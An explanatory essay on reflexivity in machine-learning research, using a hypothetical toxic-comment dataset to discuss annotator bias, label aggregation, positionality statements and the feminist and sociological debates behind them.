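# Reflexivity in machine-learning research: what it means and how researchers try to document it

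## What reflexivity asks of a machine-learning researcher

Reflexivity means continually examining how a researcher's own position, assumptions and institutions shape the research, and changing the research when that examination gives reason to. The idea comes from feminist philosophy and sociology, and ethnographers and other qualitative researchers have practised it for decades. Machine learning has no comparable tradition. Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021), in *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, found that people who build image datasets valued impartiality at the expense of describing their own positions. The paper also reports that machine learning more broadly had no documented culture of reflexivity about its values. Researchers who study the social effects of algorithms have been pressing their colleagues to develop one and to write down what they find.

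### A team builds a dataset of toxic comments

In a hypothetical example, three computer scientists at an American university set out to build a dataset of several thousand reader comments from news sites, each labeled "toxic" or "not toxic". Other people will use it to train a classifier, a program that labels new comments in the same way. Real projects involve choices like this team's. Cambo and Gergle (2022), in *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity*, use the same kind of project to show how much discretion a data scientist has.

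Before it has any data, the team has already decided that toxic language is the problem with comment sections and that software should find it. The developers of Perspective API, a well-known web service that scores text for toxicity, reached the same view, and outsiders can follow how they got there. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the service to a meeting between staff at Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, and women who had been targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video-game world. The developers concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations. They added a Pew Research finding that 27% of American internet users had chosen not to post something after seeing someone harassed, and the observation that human moderators cannot keep up with the volume. With the problem framed this way, machine learning seemed the obvious solution.

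These steps are reasonable, but the three computer scientists know how to build classifiers, so they see the problem as one of classification. A professional moderator might have asked for more moderators. A woman who had lived through Gamergate might worry less about rude words than about four hundred strangers arriving on the same afternoon, which a classifier that evaluates one comment at a time will not detect.

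Next they need comments, and they take an archive of English-language news comments because it is large and free. For *Designing Data* (2023), Hopkins, Hohman and colleagues interviewed 24 people with long experience of machine learning and data collection at a large technology company, and report that early collection relies heavily on this kind of convenience sampling. One interviewee asked, "how do we know who and what is missing?" Researchers sampled more deliberately for *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), drawing 25,500 comments from a collection of 2 million: 8,500 that mention African Americans, 8,500 that mention LGBTQ people and 8,500 without a label for either group. This works well for a study of those two groups, but the researchers had to name the groups before they could draw the comments. The invented team would have to do the same, and its members will think first of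 the groups they belong to or read about.

Then somebody has to define "toxic". Jigsaw's definition was "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that may make you leave a discussion". Whether a comment fits depends on who "you" are. A person who has spent ten years on rough gaming forums will leave very few discussions, while a person who gets abuse every week may leave early or may have stopped noticing it. Tech Policy Press' *Examining the use of the words health and toxicity in content moderation* reports that people interpret the definition through their own values. If the three computer scientists test the wording only on one another, they may agree on what it means and conclude that it is clear.

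The team hires annotators through an online marketplace to label the comments. The evidence that position matters is fairly direct at this step. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies with politically and demographically varied participants. More conservative annotators, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English, a dialect, as toxic. These associations don't show exactly what produces the ratings, but either way the team may well get different labels from a different set of annotators.

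Balancing the pool of annotators by gender or race helps less than one might hope. Cambo and Gergle cite earlier work on a toxic-comment dataset in which women agreed with one another less than men did, which made "the women's view" hard to define. In the same work, some models trained only on women's labels made predictions closer to the men's labels.

When annotators disagree about whether a post is toxic, researchers have to choose how to combine their ratings into one label. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) uses 571 posts with six ratings each on a five-point scale, and labels a post toxic if its average rating is above 2.5. The paper describes this as a majority vote, but the two methods can give different labels. If four annotators rate a post 2 and the other two rate it 4, the average is 2.67, so the post is labeled toxic even though four of the six rated it below the threshold. Averaging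 can let a strongly offended minority determine the label, which a majority vote would not. A team may pick one method or the other because it is the default in somebody's code.

Data scientists also use statistics such as Cohen's kappa to measure how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. Cambo and Gergle point out that the field has no standard statistic and no standard threshold below which to reject the labels. A team that blames disagreement on sloppy work will throw out the disputed comments, while a team that thinks people differ about toxicity will keep them, and perhaps keep all six ratings.

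The last choice is how to score a classifier that learns from the data. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 comments in a test set are toxic. Classifier A misses 20 of the toxic comments and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones. Classifier B misses 10 and wrongly flags 20. Each makes 30 mistakes, so both are 97% accurate, and a team that reports accuracy will rate them equally. A commenter who has faced harassment would probably prefer B, but a speaker of African American English whose ordinary sentences are among the 20 that B wrongly flags would not.

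The team might also compare its classifier with Perspective API, which *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in several research fields. If it does, it adopts Jigsaw's idea of toxicity along with the scores. Perspective API's last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

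### Position, bias, reflection and transparency

Positionality is where a person stands socially, professionally and intellectually in relation to what they study. For the invented team, it includes race, gender and first language, as well as their computer-science training, their university employer and whoever pays for the annotators. Their training probably did more than anything else to determine how they framed the problem, and a discussion of positionality limited to demographic traits would leave that out.

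Bias is a narrower notion, a systematic lean in the data or the conclusions that distorts what they are supposed to record. A researcher's position can cause bias, but it can also help the researcher catch it. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, notes in its guidance for project teams that a person's background can bring insights the rest of the team lacks and can also let prejudices slip into decisions unnoticed. If one of the three computer scientists had grown up speaking African American English, she might have noticed on the first afternoon that harmless sentences were labeled "toxic". Without her, those labels could stay in the dataset. With a concept like toxicity, it is hard to tell bias from honest difference because there are no agreed answers to check the labels against.

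Reflection and reflexivity are different, though many writers use the words interchangeably. Reflection means thinking back over the work, without necessarily examining one's own part in producing it. After the release, for example, the team might notice that agreement among annotators was low and decide to write clearer instructions next time. That reflection would be useful, but to be reflexive they would have to ask why they had expected six strangers to agree, and whose reading of the comments they had been treating as the correct one.

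In *QUINTA*, a framework for reflexive data science, Boyd (2025) draws on social scientists who locate the difference in the depth of engagement and in accountability for one's own privilege. Boyd describes reflexivity as iterative, with the researcher returning to the questions at each stage. Hopkins and colleagues make the exercise more concrete by having researchers compare their assumptions with alternative perspectives. The team could ask a professional moderator, or people the comments insult, to label fifty comments, and see where those labels differ from its own. The examination has changed the research if the team then rewrites the definition or hires different annotators.

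Suppose the team reports everything: the archive, the full definition, the number of annotators and their pay, the average, the cut-off of 2.5 and the accuracy. Another group could then repeat the whole procedure. This transparency is worth having, but the team could achieve it without ever asking why a news archive, an average, or a classifier at all seemed the natural choice. According to Boyd, transparency is key to working reflexively but does not entail it.

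In *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) conclude from fieldwork and thirty interviews that decisions based on taken-for-granted power differences mostly seem self-evident to the people involved, and so go undocumented. Cambo and Gergle argue that even with a full list of choices, a reader may struggle to work out whose outlook the finished model represents.

The team might also question itself hard, replace half its annotators and publish nothing about why. Miceli and colleagues hold that documentation is not itself reflection and does not guarantee it, and that reflexivity can be valuable in itself. On that view the team would be reflexive, but people who use its dataset would have no way of knowing what it had done.

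### Where the demand comes from

Fairness researchers study whether algorithmic systems treat people and groups justly, how to measure injustice, and what to do about it. They would want to know, for example, whether the toxic-comment classifier flags harmless comments in African American English more often than harmless comments in other dialects.

Critical data studies is research on how people make data, who gets to make them, and how the data affect power. Rieder and Skop's work on Perspective API is a good example. It focuses mostly on the partnerships, labour and value judgements the service depends on, and spends little time on whether the scores are biased. A scholar in this field might ask the invented team how three computer scientists came to define toxicity for everyone who downloads their file.

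Much of this work appears at FAccT, the computing society ACM's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, call it the central venue for scholars in the area. The conference draws on computer science, law, the social sciences and the humanities (UT Austin School of Information, 2026), so some of its authors come from fields where writing about one's own position is routine, while others have never had to do it. It is also growing, and received a record 985 full submissions for its ninth meeting, up from 812, according to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026).

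### The positionality statement and the documentation form

Researchers who are expected to show reflexivity in writing do so mainly through two documents. One is the positionality statement, a passage in a paper in which the authors describe their position and, ideally, its effect on the work. In its author guide for the 2027 conference, ACM FAccT (2026) asks for an optional short summary of how the authors' background and experiences "inform or shape the work". The statement comes after the main text and does not count towards the page limit. Authors leave it out of the anonymous submission if it might identify them, so reviewers may accept a paper without having seen it.

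The invented team could write: "The authors are computer scientists at an American university. Two are white men and one is an Asian American woman." Or it could write: "None of us speaks African American English. In a pilot round we could not tell whether some comments were hostile, so we hired annotators who speak the dialect and report their labels separately." With the first version, readers have to guess what difference the authors' identities made, whereas the second shows that the team hired annotators because its own members didn't speak the dialect.

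A dataset documentation form is a set of questions or fields that a dataset's creators fill in. Common examples in the literature are the datasheet, the data statement and the dataset nutrition label. Depending on the form, the creators explain why they made the dataset, who took part, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and what uses they recommend. Unlike a positionality statement, which describes the people behind a piece of research, the form describes the dataset. Hopkins and colleagues observe that such documentation typically arrives with the release and does not shape development. By then the invented team has already paid its annotators, so asking different people would be expensive.

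Either document can look complete without examining anything. Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025), in *Disclosure without Engagement*, analysed every positionality statement at FAccT from 2018 to 2024. They found some thoughtful statements, but also a pattern of authors disclosing an identity without discussing its effect on the work. The practical questions are whether researchers can give a reflexive account of their own work when the assumptions that matter most seem natural to them, and whether a reader who has only the document can tell a good account from an empty one.

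## Philosophical arguments for and against examining the researcher

Philosophers and sociologists debated whether researchers can see their own assumptions long before anyone put the question to computer scientists. Many thought that researchers can see some of these assumptions with help, but they disagreed about where the help should come from. Some critics doubt that examining one's own assumptions is worth much.

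### Haraway against the view from nowhere

In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), the historian of science Donna Haraway tried to preserve objectivity while disagreeing with both its defenders and its critics. The defenders promised knowledge that does not depend on who produced it. The critics, mostly sociologists of science, replied that scientific claims are moves in a contest for power and that no insider's account deserves special trust. Haraway had some sympathy with the critics, but thought that if they were right, feminists could not say that their own accounts of the world were better than the ones they attacked.

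Haraway builds her argument on vision. A dog sees little colour but devotes a large part of its brain to smell, an insect has compound eyes, and a spy satellite has a camera that somebody designed. Each picks up some things and misses others. People forget this when they look at a colour picture of Jupiter, which seems simply to show the planet, although engineers assembled it from digital signals. Haraway calls the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere "the god trick". She thinks it is an illusion and that it lets people avoid responsibility, because nobody can ask who made the claim, with what instruments, and what they were in no position to see.

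Her alternative is situated knowledge, which comes from a particular place and is therefore partial. On this account, observers are objective when they make clear where they are looking from and others can hold them to it. The invented team building a dataset of toxic comments would be performing the god trick if it wrote "this comment is toxic." A situated claim would be "Four of our six annotators, all recruited online in the United States, said this comment might make them leave a discussion." This sounds weaker, but other people can check it and object that the team asked the wrong six people.

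Haraway rejects relativism, the view that all positions are equally good. She calls it another god trick, since a person who declares all positions equal is also claiming to stand outside them. She prefers the vantage points of people with little power, who are less likely to be fooled by claims to see everything. But she warns that these positions are not "innocent" either, and that more powerful scholars can romanticise them or claim to speak from them.

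Haraway's essay gives less support to positionality statements than their authors might expect. "We are not immediately present to ourselves," she writes, and she argues that critical positioning, not identity, produces science. Such positioning takes skill, instruments and other people. An author who lists her race and gender has reported her identity but may not have done any critical positioning.

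Haraway says much less about how to achieve this kind of objectivity, so a computer scientist could finish *Situated Knowledges* fully persuaded and still not know what to change. Bhavnani (1993), in *Tracing the Contours*, argued that feminists needed criteria for judging whether research achieves it. *The Promise of Feminist Reflexivities* (2004) argued that Haraway's concepts still needed development and called for a collective research programme to do this.

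### Strong objectivity, premise by premise

The philosopher Sandra Harding offers something closer to a procedure. She thinks the trouble with the usual idea of objectivity is that it is too weak. The argument of Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, goes roughly like this:

1. All researchers belong to some society, and its beliefs shape their research.
2. Those beliefs act as evidence at every stage, from the choice of a problem to the decision to stop collecting data.
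3. Scientific method can expose values on which researchers differ, but it has no procedure for exposing values that they all share.
4. Some social positions make shared values easier to question. Research that starts from the lives of marginalised people raises questions that do not occur to members of dominant groups.
5. So researchers should examine themselves and their communities as critically as they examine their subject matter, and should start from marginalised lives when they do it.

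Harding calls the resulting standard "strong objectivity" and the self-examination it requires "strong reflexivity". The fourth premise is the core of standpoint theory.

The third premise is hard to fault. Repeating an experiment in a second laboratory tends to reveal values that differ between the two groups, but not assumptions that both groups share. The same thing can happen to the toxic-comment team. Suppose two annotators who don't know African American English label the same 1,000 comments, and both mark the same 40 harmless ones as toxic. If they also agree about the other 960, Cohen's kappa is 1, the maximum. Adding a third annotator who speaks the dialect would lower the agreement but improve the data, because that annotator would recognize the 40 comments as harmless.

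Harding also points out that much of research happens before researchers test their hypotheses. On the conventional view, scientific method sets rules for the testing but not for the earlier steps of choosing a problem and defining key concepts. A team can therefore test a toxicity classifier scrupulously against a definition of "toxic" that nobody has examined.

More readers will doubt the fourth premise. Harding's main illustration comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, who observed that men in ruling groups could immerse themselves in abstract work because women looked after bodies, children and houses. The better the women did this, the less it looked like work, and some scholars attributed it to nature. Anyone who starts from the life of a woman who does the cleaning will ask who gives her this work and why, and the answers also explain something about the men's lives.

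For Harding, the questions come from marginalised lives, but the answers may lie elsewhere, such as in policymakers' decisions. Starting from those lives does not guarantee a good result, and researchers need not be marginalised themselves to do it. Hegel was not a slave, and Marx was not a factory worker. Harding also rejects relativism as firmly as Haraway does. She says, for example, that the theory that women's uteruses wander around when they take mathematics courses is not as true as its denial.

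Even with these qualifications, Harding has less evidence for the fourth premise than for the third. She cites a large body of feminist research in biology and the social sciences uncovering sexist bias that supposedly neutral research had missed. She also holds that values which advance democracy have systematically led to less distorted beliefs. But we cannot infer from these successes how often research that started from marginalised lives went wrong, or how often ordinary criticism would have caught the same errors a little later.

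Somebody also has to decide whose lives to start from. The toxic-comment team could start from at least two groups, people who receive a lot of abuse and dialect speakers whose harmless comments get flagged, and the two groups may want different classifiers. Harding expects conflicts like this and thinks research should start from many lives, including lives at odds with one another. She doesn't say what to do when different starting points lead to different datasets.

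Harding answers at length the objection that science could keep the ideal of value-neutral results and simply extend its methods to cover the choice of problems. Starting from marginalised lives would then be one more technique for removing bias. She replies that value-neutral results are impossible because results always contain assumptions of their time. She also finds it odd to rely on political values throughout the research to reach a result free of them. These are fair points, but a research team would do much the same things on either view, so a reader who dislikes the word "standpoint" could still accept most of her advice as good method.

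### Collins and the matrix of domination

In *Black Feminist Thought* (1990), the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described society as a "matrix of domination" rather than a single ladder with a top and a bottom. Race, class and gender interlock, so one person can suffer from one system and benefit from another, as when a white woman is disadvantaged by her sex but benefits from her race. The matrix operates in individual biographies, in the culture of groups and in social institutions. Very few people are purely oppressors or purely victims, and nobody sees society simply from below.

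Collins concludes that each group's knowledge is partial and unfinished, and that groups have to test their ideas on one another. An idea has the best claim to be objective when groups with different standpoints each find it true by their own methods. This fits well with Harding's third premise. If people who share few assumptions reach the same conclusion, a common bias is a less likely explanation. The test still cannot expose an assumption that every group shares.

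Collins wants dialogue to preserve the standpoint she starts from. In a passage Harding quotes, Collins says that Black feminist thought needs coalitions with other groups but must keep Black women at the centre, and that other groups cannot produce it without them.

Collins also gives the most direct argument for wanting to know who an author is. She once asked a class to evaluate a prominent Black male scholar's analysis of Black feminism. Her students would not discuss his reasoning until they knew about his relationships with Black women, whether he was married, and what class he came from. They used the answers to judge whether he cared about the subject. Collins defends this as part of an ethic of personal accountability, in which a person's character and conduct count when judging their claims, though many academics would call it an ad hominem argument. A positionality statement is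 a poor substitute for that discussion because the author, rather than the audience, chooses which questions to answer.

### Bourdieu's three biases

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu also wanted researchers to examine themselves, but he had little patience with autobiography. *An Invitation to Reflexive Sociology* (1992), which he wrote with Loïc Wacquant, distinguishes three sources of bias.

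One of the three biases comes from a researcher's social origins, such as class, sex and ethnicity. Bourdieu and Wacquant consider it the most obvious and the easiest to control, because colleagues can notice it and point it out.

Another bias comes from the researcher's position in the academic field, where people compete for jobs and rewards. A young scholar who wants a career will pick problems that the field already thinks are important. In their field, the three computer scientists can publish a paper on a new dataset or a higher accuracy score, but probably not one that recommends hiring more moderators. They could share this bias even if they came from different continents.

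The third bias comes from the detached stance of scholarship. Scholars have the time to treat life as a spectacle to interpret, while the people they study have to act. Bourdieu often used the example of gifts. An anthropologist who charts who gave what to whom sees a cycle in which every gift is eventually reciprocated. But the giver does not know at the time whether anything will come back, and the chart leaves out this uncertainty, which made the exchange a gift rather than a purchase. Annotating comments has a similar effect. The annotator categorizes a comment weeks later, whereas the person who received it was in the middle of an argument and had to decide whether to reply.

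A statement that lists the authors' race, gender and nationality deals only with the first bias, the one Bourdieu and Wacquant worry about least.

### Where the four disagree

Bourdieu and the feminists Haraway and Harding all look beyond the individual researcher. Bourdieu directs attention to the assumptions built into a discipline's tools, which he thinks the discipline has to examine collectively. Haraway writes that situated knowledges are about communities, not isolated individuals, and Harding says that personal fingerprints are not her problem. None of the three would be satisfied by a paragraph about the author. Collins, whose students wanted to know about one man's marriage, has the most interest in the individual.

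Harding and Bourdieu disagree about whether to examine a field from outside or from within. In *Objectivity for Sciences from Below*, Harding defends the strong objectivity programme, which assumes that a critic gains the necessary distance by taking up a standpoint outside the discipline. Bourdieu would turn sociology's own methods on sociologists and rely on their competitors to keep them honest. He also doubted that domination makes people see clearly. In his later work on gender, he argued that the dominated often understand their situation through categories that suit those who dominate them, which makes the situation seem natural.

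Harding answers this by asking researchers to start from marginalised people's lives, which is different from believing whatever marginalised people say. She thinks women need to learn feminism just as men do. But then much depends on the analyst's skill, which brings her position closer to Bourdieu's.

According to Kukla (2008), standpoint theorists hold that different standpoints give different access to objective truths, and that some have more potential than others. Research on annotators supports the first claim more than the second. *Annotators with Attitudes* found that people's politics and racial attitudes correlate with how they rate the same comments, which is roughly what Haraway, Harding and Collins would all predict. It did not show whose ratings are better. There is a fairly good argument that speakers of a dialect know more about sentences written in it, because they understand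 them. It is much less clear what knowing better would mean when the question is whether an insult is bad enough to drive someone out of a discussion.

### Objections to reflexivity itself

The geographer Gillian Rose accepted most of this but thought her colleagues were asking for the impossible. In *Situating knowledges*, Rose (1997) writes that feminist geographers usually recommend a reflexivity that aims, at least as an ideal, at a full understanding of the researcher, the people researched and the context. She begins with her own failure to achieve this and argues that anyone would fail. To locate herself exactly in a landscape of power, a researcher would have to see the whole landscape, which is the god trick again. A researcher's position also forms partly during the research, as she and the people she studies respond to each other.

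Rose's argument seems decisive against complete self-knowledge, but Haraway never promised that, and researchers can do without it. The sociologist May (2010) observes that reflexive thought always takes place against a background of unexamined assumptions, and that people could not act without some of them. They can still revise these assumptions as they learn. When the toxic-comment team runs a pilot round and finds that it cannot tell whether some comments are hostile, it learns something important about its position from the comments, without deep introspection.

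If no examination is ever complete, a reader can always say that the researchers should have gone further, and the researchers have no principled place to stop. Anyone who demands reflexivity therefore has to ask for something more specific, such as checking who can understand the data.

Michael Lynch's objection is more sweeping. In *Against Reflexivity as an Academic Virtue and Source of Privileged Knowledge* (2000), he surveys the many meanings sociologists give to reflexivity and complains that they use the word to praise their own work. Lynch belongs to ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of one another in everyday life. In his view, all human action is reflexive in an ordinary way because people constantly rely on context to understand and be understood, so there is no unreflexive research to compare the reflexive kind with. Scholars' deliberate efforts to examine themselves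 may be interesting, dull or wrong, and Lynch thinks that trying to be reflexive brings nobody closer to the truth than trying to be objective does.

Melvin Pollner, another ethnomethodologist, complained that Lynch leaves the analyst with no vantage point. A more useful reply, from an article quoted by argadini, a contributor to an online philosophy forum, is that reflexivity comes in different forms and degrees. Everyone relies on context, but only some people ask which context they rely on, and fewer change their research as a result.

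Still, Lynch is right that researchers gain no special authority by examining themselves. A team can question itself honestly and then draw a silly conclusion. It might decide that, since its members are outsiders, it should defer to one outspoken volunteer who turns out to have unusual views. The value of the examination depends on whether it turned up something true and useful, which has to be judged in each case. Lynch's objection undermines the idea that researchers deserve credit merely for practising reflexivity, but not the practice itself.

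### Objections to confession

Wanda Pillow, who works on qualitative research in education, finds in *Confession, Catharsis, or Cure?* (2003) that researchers use reflexivity to show that they know themselves, that they know the people they study, that their account is true, and that they have overcome the limits of their own position. An author who confesses to being an outsider may feel better, and readers may trust the rest of the paper more, although nothing else in it has changed. Pillow wants to keep reflexivity but recommends "reflexivities of discomfort", in which researchers leave the difficulties unresolved in their writing.

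A weakness of that advice is that authors can learn to perform discomfort once it becomes the mark of a serious researcher. Guidance from the University of Warwick suggests a simpler remedy. It separates the lifelong project of examining oneself from explaining how the author's position affected a particular study, which is what a reader wants to know. Authors who write only about the effect on the study have less room for confessing discomfort.

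More recent critics have made Pillow's complaint political. Gani and Khan (2024), in *Positionality Statements as a Function of Coloniality*, argue that statements can put white authors back at the centre of attention, relieve their guilt and hide the power they exercise. Subramani (2026), in *Complicity or accountability?*, makes a similar case about global health and bioethics, describing four ways an invented privileged scholar called Hotspot might use a statement. Hotspot might admit privilege and do nothing more, or advertise self-awareness. Hotspot might also treat the statement as a confession, in which "I am complicit" comes to mean "I am now innocent", or declare solidarity with poorer partners while keeping control of the authorship, funding and agenda.

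Subramani draws on conferences, workshops, classrooms and published papers without counting how common any of this is, but some of the anecdotes are still informative. White scholars at conferences, for instance, have said that they know they are white but cannot change their skin, which acknowledges privilege while excusing the speaker from doing anything about it.

Subramani wants much more reflexivity, including a willingness to give up positions of power, to let other people set the agenda, and sometimes not to do the research at all. Subramani's complaint is about short lists of identities that authors do not connect to anything they did, which Subramani calls thin statements.

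Most of this criticism does not apply to a statement that reports a decision, like the better of the toxic-comment team's two versions, because researchers gain little absolution by explaining why they hired annotators who speak a dialect. Subramani might still ask whether the new annotators had any say in the definition of "toxic" or were only paid to apply it.

### Three reasons to leave the statement out

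Other critics think that even well-written positionality statements are a mistake. *Positionality and Its Problems* (Savolainen et al., 2023) accepts that the worries behind the statements are genuine but gives three reasons to avoid writing them.

One argument against positionality statements is that nobody can write a credible one, because a researcher's position also limits how well they can describe it. Glessmer (2024) summarises the point as people being unaware of their unconscious biases. If this were entirely right, it would also count against reflexivity, since a private examination has the same limits as a published one.

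The objection is only partly right, because a biased person can still report facts. "None of us speaks African American English" is true or false whatever the authors' unconscious attitudes, and a colleague could check it. The objection is much stronger against claims about influence, such as "our backgrounds made us more sensitive to harassment", because the reader has to rely on the authors' view of their own minds, which is the view in doubt. But a positionality statement should ideally explain how the authors' backgrounds affected the work. Authors can partly avoid this problem by saying less about what they felt and describing what they changed, since changes leave traces that other people can inspect.

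The second reason is that statements are unnecessary. Savolainen and colleagues hold that science reduces bias because scholars seek the truth collectively, competing under common rules, and that individual scholars' biographies do not matter to this process. They would prefer that scholars work on those rules, protect the freedom to contribute, and insist on transparent and rigorous methods.

Here Harding partly agrees with them. She also believes that communities produce knowledge, and she grants in her third premise that criticism exposes values on which the critics differ. She worries about a community whose members all share the value in question. So the disagreement is largely about a factual question, whether the people who review and criticise a given piece of research are varied enough to notice what its authors missed. A statement adds little if they are. If they aren't, the remedy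 is to bring in different critics, and a statement still adds little unless it helps readers notice who is absent. This is a strong argument against relying on statements, but it doesn't apply to Bourdieu's kind of reflexivity, which is itself a collective examination of how a field works.

The third reason is that asking scholars for personal information undermines the norms that keep research impartial, such as the norm that reviewers should judge a paper without regard to who wrote it. Collins's students would disagree, but a reviewer with a grudge could ask the same questions about an author's class and marriage and get the same answers. ACM FAccT protects the review by requiring anonymous submissions, but readers of the published paper will still see the statement.

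Disclosure can also hurt the author. Glessmer reports a 2024 argument by Oswald that journals and reviewers who demand statements can force people to "out" themselves, and do so without acknowledging their own power. A gay researcher may have good reasons not to come out to every future employer. This objection applies only to compulsory statements about identity, so authors could still examine themselves in private or volunteer what they choose.

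### The case for keeping the statement

Pownall and Cordoba defend the practice in an article for Wonkhe, a British higher-education website. They think statements belong in all research, including quantitative work, because people always choose the questions, the data and the comparisons. They argue that statements encourage researchers to consider whose perspectives they have left out, let readers see parts of the process that usually stay hidden, and keep ethical questions open after a committee has approved the project.

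Every researcher's background may well affect the work, but this supports reflexivity better than it supports positionality statements, because a paragraph by the researcher won't necessarily tell readers how. Pownall and Cordoba partly concede this when they say that statements often shrink to brief descriptions or checklists of identity, and that the benefits come if authors do them well. Karhulahti (2024), in *Positionality statements in science*, attaches a similar condition, finding statements useful across many fields "when they are used knowingly". The defence is hard to dispute with that condition, but it is unclear how many actual statements meet it.

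Positionality statements were still disputed in 2026. *Positionality Powers*, a conference paper from that August, asks whether they are a useful feminist method. Its abstract attributes to anti-feminists the charge that the statements rely too heavily on essentialism, the assumption that belonging to a group fixes how a person thinks. *The Retreat to Positionality Statements*, published in *Theory & Psychology* in May 2026, criticizes the assumptions behind the practice, which it describes as authors disclosing personal characteristics that they think influenced their work. That description fits a statement about race and gender, but not one in which three computer scientists explain that they framed a social problem as a classification task because their field taught them classification and its conferences publish it.

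## Definitions and recurring themes in fairness and critical data studies

*Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997), published long before fairness research had its own conference, describes how a technical field teaches its members to see problems in a certain way. Philip Agre, who trained in artificial intelligence at MIT in the 1980s and later moved towards the social sciences, drew on his own experience. AI researchers at the time explained most action as planning, in which a program works out a series of steps and then carries them out. Agre came to doubt that people get through an ordinary day this way, but he struggled to say so in terms his colleagues would accept. They used "plan" so loosely that almost any behaviour could count as one. They also judged ideas largely by whether somebody could build a working program with them, so they gave little weight to a criticism that came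 without one.

Agre's remedy, critical technical practice, was for researchers to keep building systems while examining the assumptions in their own methods. He thought technical problems were a good place to look for those assumptions. If the toxic-comment team's classifier stopped improving at 80% accuracy, the usual response would be to try a larger model or buy more labels. Agre would also have the team consider whether it is stuck because toxicity depends partly on the earlier conversation, which a single comment doesn't show.

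In *Situating methods in the magic of Big Data and AI* (2018), M. C. Elish and danah boyd (a different scholar from the Boyd who wrote *QUINTA*) brought a similar idea to data science. They suggested thinking of machine learning as a kind of computational ethnography. Ethnographers study people by spending time among them, and they expect to explain how they got access, what they could not see and how they arrived at their interpretation. People who train models also interpret a social world, through data that someone collected for a purpose, but they rarely have to give readers a comparable account. Miceli and colleagues read Elish and boyd as arguing that knowledge work is situated and therefore needs methodological reflection.

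In *Data Feminism* (2020), Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein added a moral demand. Miceli and colleagues report that they define reflexivity as the ability to reflect on, and take responsibility for, one's position in Collins's matrix of domination. They recommend asking "who questions" about data science, such as who does it, for whom, and in whose interests. A team could satisfy Elish and boyd with a frank and detailed account of its methods, but to satisfy D'Ignazio and Klein it would also have to say who benefits from the arrangement that let three computer scientists define toxicity, and accept some responsibility for that arrangement.

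The definition leaves open what taking responsibility involves, which probably depends on who is doing it. In most discussions of reflexivity, the researcher is privileged and is coming to terms with an advantage. *Archaeology of Self*, a study of a data activism programme, describes African American high school and college students who learned data science alongside art-based work and partnerships with social justice organisations. The programme asked them to examine their own racial identity, and in interviews they described becoming better able to question bias in themselves and in the data science process. The interviews are good evidence of how the students came to see themselves, but weaker evidence that they went on to handle data differently.

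### One researcher or a whole production chain

Other definitions focus more on the individual. In *The Future of Reflexivity in Practice*, the methodologist Alejandro defines reflexivity as making our beliefs, assumptions and dispositions conscious and explicit and examining how they shape knowledge, which involves "taking oneself as an object of study". The Turing Way, an open handbook for data scientists, describes it as using self-reflection to understand ourselves and our beliefs, and how these influence the knowledge we create. Its prompts begin with identity, such as what the reader's culture considers ethical that other cultures may see differently. Several prompts concern the reader's "Social Graces", a family therapy list of characteristics such as gender, religion, class and education. Others concern the shared values of the reader's lab, department and university.

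Miceli and colleagues define reflexivity as a collective consideration of the social and intellectual factors that lead to praxis, meaning practical action. They reject personal introspection as the model because datasets come out of long chains of people with unequal power. The computer vision company that orders the data writes the instructions, managers at another company pass them on, and workers collect and label the images. No single person in the chain could give a full account of it through introspection alone.

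Miceli and colleagues adapt Bourdieu's three biases to data production. A reflexive account would cover the workers' social position relative to their managers and clients, including whether workers can safely question an instruction. It would also cover the field's assumptions, such as the belief that a face reveals a person's racial category. And it would challenge the idea that the people who make data stand outside it, which Miceli and colleagues find in expressions like "raw data".

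Under the individual definitions, each of the three computer scientists on the toxic-comment team could work through a list of prompts alone. The collective definition would require them to bring in the annotators and someone from the marketplace that recruits them, and to ask whether an annotator who found the definition of "toxic" silly would have told anyone.

| Source | People under examination | Subject of the examination | Timing | Expected change |
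|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agre | AI researchers, as members of a field | The field's vocabulary and methods | While building, especially when the work gets stuck | The technical work itself |
| Elish and boyd | People who practise machine learning | Their methods, and the position from which they interpret data | During the analysis | A more candid account of the method's strengths and weaknesses |
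| D'Ignazio and Klein | The individual, within systems of power | Their position in the matrix of domination | No fixed stage | The person takes responsibility, in a form left open |
| Miceli and colleagues | Everyone who takes part in producing the data | Social positions, the field's assumptions, and relations between organisations | Throughout data work, as a precondition for documenting it | Documentation shows how power shaped the data, and workers can raise questions |
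| Alejandro | The researcher | Beliefs, assumptions and dispositions | No fixed stage | These become conscious and explicit |
| The Turing Way | The data scientist, with some questions about the lab | Identity, beliefs and shared values | No fixed stage | The data scientist understands their influence on the work |

The last column matters most for anyone who hopes that reflexivity will improve datasets. Under the two individual definitions, from Alejandro and The Turing Way, a researcher could fully examine and understand their assumptions and still release the same dataset. Both definitions are presumably meant to achieve more than that, and a person who recognizes an assumption may well act on it. But only Agre makes different technical work the goal. The collective definition comes second closest, since Miceli and colleagues want workers to be able to challenge their instructions, although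 they say less about how a client should respond.

### Turning the idea into questions

Readers looking for reflexivity in a document need something more specific than a definition, such as a codebook, which is a list of defined categories that analysts use to classify passages consistently. *Evaluating Structured Documentation as a Tool for Reflexivity in Dataset Development* (May 2026) applies a codebook to dataset documentation.

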